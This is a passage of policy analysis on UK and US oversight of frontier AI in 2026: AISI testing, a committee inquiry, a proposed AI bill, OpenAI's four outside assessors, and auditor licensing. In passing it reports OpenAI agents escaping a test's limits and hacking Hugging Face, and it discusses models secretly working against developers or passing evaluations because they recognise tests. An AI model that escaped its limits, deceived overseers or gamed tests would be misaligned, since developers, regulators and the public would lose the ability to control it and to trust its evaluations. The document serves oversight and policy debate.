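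Three days earlier, Chi Onwurah had written to Narayan on behalf of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. Onwurah asked what reporting rules applied to such incidents, and whether the government still thought the companies' voluntary commitments were enough. She asked for a reply by 18 September and planned to publish it. The science minister later wrote to the committee about ARIA, which Onwurah's letter had also covered, but no reply to the questions on AI safety appears to be public.

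Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne about regulation on 23 September, saying that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This statement did not commit the government to any intervention.

De Zoete appeared before Byrne's committee in public on 13 October. Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees spoke first, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), and MPs immediately put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The witness list in the committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) shows that De Zoete followed with two senior officials, including the head of the Cabinet Office. This was a good way to run a hearing because the companies had to answer their critics the same afternoon, and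 AISI had to answer after both.

The committee published its report five weeks later. By convention the government replies within two months, so its answer is due in January.

### Should Britain pass a law?

Labour ministers once planned to go further than voluntary testing. Peter Kyle said the party would work to make the companies' commitments mandatory, according to a 2025 briefing by ControlAI, which campaigns for AI regulation. ControlAI also wrote that the government had promised to turn AISI from an advisory body into a statutory one. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described a bill that officials were then drafting to address frontier AI's risks to public safety.

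In July 2025 an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers. In a written answer headed "AI Security Institute", the minister Feryal Clark repeated the policy of regulating most AI systems at the point of use and did not mention the institute. Narayan gave a similar answer in May 2026, citing existing rules and new powers over illegal content from chatbots, according to Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026). His tone had changed by October, when he said "We will legislate wherever necessary", as ITPro reported, but the frontier AI bill has still not appeared.

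The government has instead added a clause on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services. It tabled the clause on 19 October and plans to follow it with secondary legislation and an industry consultation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Commentators disagree about how much the clause would do. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argued that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products and punish those that refused. For example, the law might cover a developer because an energy company used its model.

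Jack Miller of the company HelmGuard thought the clause did too little. In *Cyber security*, he described a power to gather information after someone loses control of an AI agent, with near misses reported voluntarily, if at all. On his reading, the clause would give AISI no right to see a model before release. When Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Much will depend on the secondary legislation, so the government could not yet explain to MPs how far the power would reach.

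Byrne's committee wants a separate AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would provide the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the rules. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service. ControlAI proposes making AISI the regulator instead of creating a new one.

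The committee's division of work is better. AISI does joint research with Google DeepMind and gets much of its best information from engineers who trust it. It would find both harder to do if it could also punish the engineers' employers. Separating the roles would not fully solve this problem, because developers would know that AISI's findings could reach the regulator.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, also wants a statutory body that could test new systems and withdraw risky ones. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, doubted that one body could know enough about every sector, from hospitals to law firms. That concern matters less for a regulator of frontier models, since only a handful of companies build them.

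Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, suggested on 5 December that developers must allow independent testing. Asked the next day whether the law could force them to, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, argued against it, saying Britain might lose access to frontier models, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. He thought having rules and "no one to regulate" was just as bad as having all the companies and no rules.

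There is some evidence on how much regulation reduces access to AI models. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. The EU has a general AI law and Britain does not, yet the gap between them is only four percentage points. These figures are not conclusive, because delaying the year's most capable model could do more harm than delaying several minor ones. They also count releases to customers, and a developer might react differently to a demand for early access.

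Reynolds's warning is strongest for that kind of demand because, as the dispute over Mythos 5.1 suggested, a British law cannot make the US government let a model leave the country. The warning is much weaker for other parts of the committee's plan. A company can report a serious incident or protect a whistleblower without handing over a model, and a large developer seems unlikely to give up its British customers to avoid those duties.

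Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants other countries to agree that independent experts can check how developers manage risks, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He plans to pursue this when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Joint rules would answer much of Reynolds's objection, since a developer could not avoid them by leaving one country. But they would need the United States and China to agree, so the committee warned ministers not to let international talks delay protections at home.

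### What should the partners publish?

Publishing an agreement is easier than passing a law, but it achieves little when the terms are as vague as Google DeepMind's promise of "priority technical access" for AISI. In the United States, even the announcement of the latest testing agreements is no longer on the Commerce Department's website.

Some private testers already publish more useful details. Several have adopted a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which covers the conditions of an evaluation and any conflicts of interest. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, used the standard to describe its work on OpenAI's Astra model, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five working days before the release, but SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its assessment. Under the standard, an independent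 evaluation often needs at least 20.

If AISI had published the same facts about its own tests, MPs would not have had to argue with Narayan in July about how compressed a test had been.

Publishing detailed findings could help criminals and competitors, and some of what makes a model safer can also help people build a more powerful one. These objections hardly apply to publishing how long a test lasted or what type of access the tester had. A developer might still refuse to work with a tester that published an embarrassing number, which is a reason to ask every developer for the same facts.

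### OpenAI's four outside assessors

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire examine its work. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can access source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training, depending on what each evaluation needs. They can also talk to the researchers and engineers responsible.

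| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether selected models, including unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss |
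| Goodfire | How models change during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems |

With this kind of access, outside organisations could answer questions that they can't answer by testing a finished model. If a model behaved well in every test because it recognised them, an outside tester who saw only its answers would pass it. Apollo can compare those answers with the training data and with the times OpenAI's staff flagged the model's behaviour or intervened. Transluce can look for dangers that OpenAI never thought to test for. In some respects the four organisations will see more than AISI is known to have seen, even though AISI works for a government.

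OpenAI has supported outside tests of early models since GPT-4 and says the outside teams apply their own methods, so the assessors should have real freedom within their assignments. But OpenAI chose the assessors and reached a separate agreement with each. Apollo will see "selected models", which might not include a worrying one. ITPro's account of the announcement does not explain who can delay a report, whether OpenAI must act on one, or what happens if it ends an agreement early. Goodfire will publish what it discovers, and OpenAI has promised reports from the programme, though the public will learn more from whether those reports contain bad news than from the promise.

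The assessors have little power to insist on better terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who gave evidence to Byrne's committee in October, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed an incentive to stay friendly with them, because they give it access to unreleased models and free computing power. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at these companies. These disclosures help readers judge METR's findings, but METR still needs the access.

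Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture has a more obvious conflict of interest. Accenture's evaluators will have access much like an Anthropic employee's, while another part of the firm helps Anthropic get businesses to use its products. NPR found that the companies' press releases did not mention the overlap.

OpenAI had reasons to invite outside assessors. It linked the agreements to its promises under the White House accord, and California's attorney general sued it in the week of the announcement, citing 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over documents that it would not voluntarily show an assessor. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and a court may take years to decide it.

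### Audits and licences

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors go beyond testing one model and examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it decides whether a model is safe. It describes four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the second, auditors see more private information and look at the company as a whole. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet has the technical means to do that.

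OpenAI's agreements seem to offer some of the access that the second level requires, but the four assessors each look at a different part of the company. To audit the whole company, someone would have to combine their findings and examine what none of them covered.

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contracts would stop a company from seeking out a lenient auditor. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to remove an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain work if audits became common. However, the proposals don't seem self-serving, because they would also restrict such organisations.

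Several American states have begun to license or register those who check AI systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the new laws. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements.

| Place | What the law or bill does | Must developers submit to a check? |
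|---|---|---|
| California | Lets a state agency approve IVOs that show expertise and independence | No |
| Connecticut | Pilots up to five IVOs | The pilot only selects the checkers |
| Illinois | Orders yearly outside audits of large frontier developers | Yes, from 2028 |
| US Congress, FRONTIER AI Act (not yet law) | Would have the Commerce Department license IVOs | Yes, every six months, for large frontier developers |

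California's law and Singapore's accreditation scheme both help buyers find a competent checker but don't require anyone to hire one. Illinois has gone further and will no longer let developers decline an audit, although they may still be able to choose the auditor.

Another draft bill in Congress would give most of the licensing to CAISI, whose small budget and unsettled leadership could make its licences less reliable. Kalkar and colleagues warn that poorly designed rules could lead to regulatory capture, and want to separate the people who pay for an evaluation from those who carry it out. One way would be for developers to pay into a common fund that assigns and pays the evaluators. A company could then not drop an evaluator after a bad report, which would address the most direct conflict of interest in private auditing.

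Kalkar and colleagues also argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the checker examined. If an IVO approves a model for drafting emails, for example, that approval should not cover an employer's use of the same model to screen job applicants. The team works for organisations in the evaluation business, which would benefit from a wider role for IVOs, but the argument is sound because an approval that still applied after the next update would give customers false confidence.

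Private checkers could also help Britain when the US government keeps a model inside the US, a problem that British law can't solve. This seems to have happened with Mythos 5.1. A licensed American organisation could still examine the model and send AISI its conclusions, if Washington allowed it. AISI would be relying on tests that it had not chosen and could not repeat, but it would still know more than it did in September.
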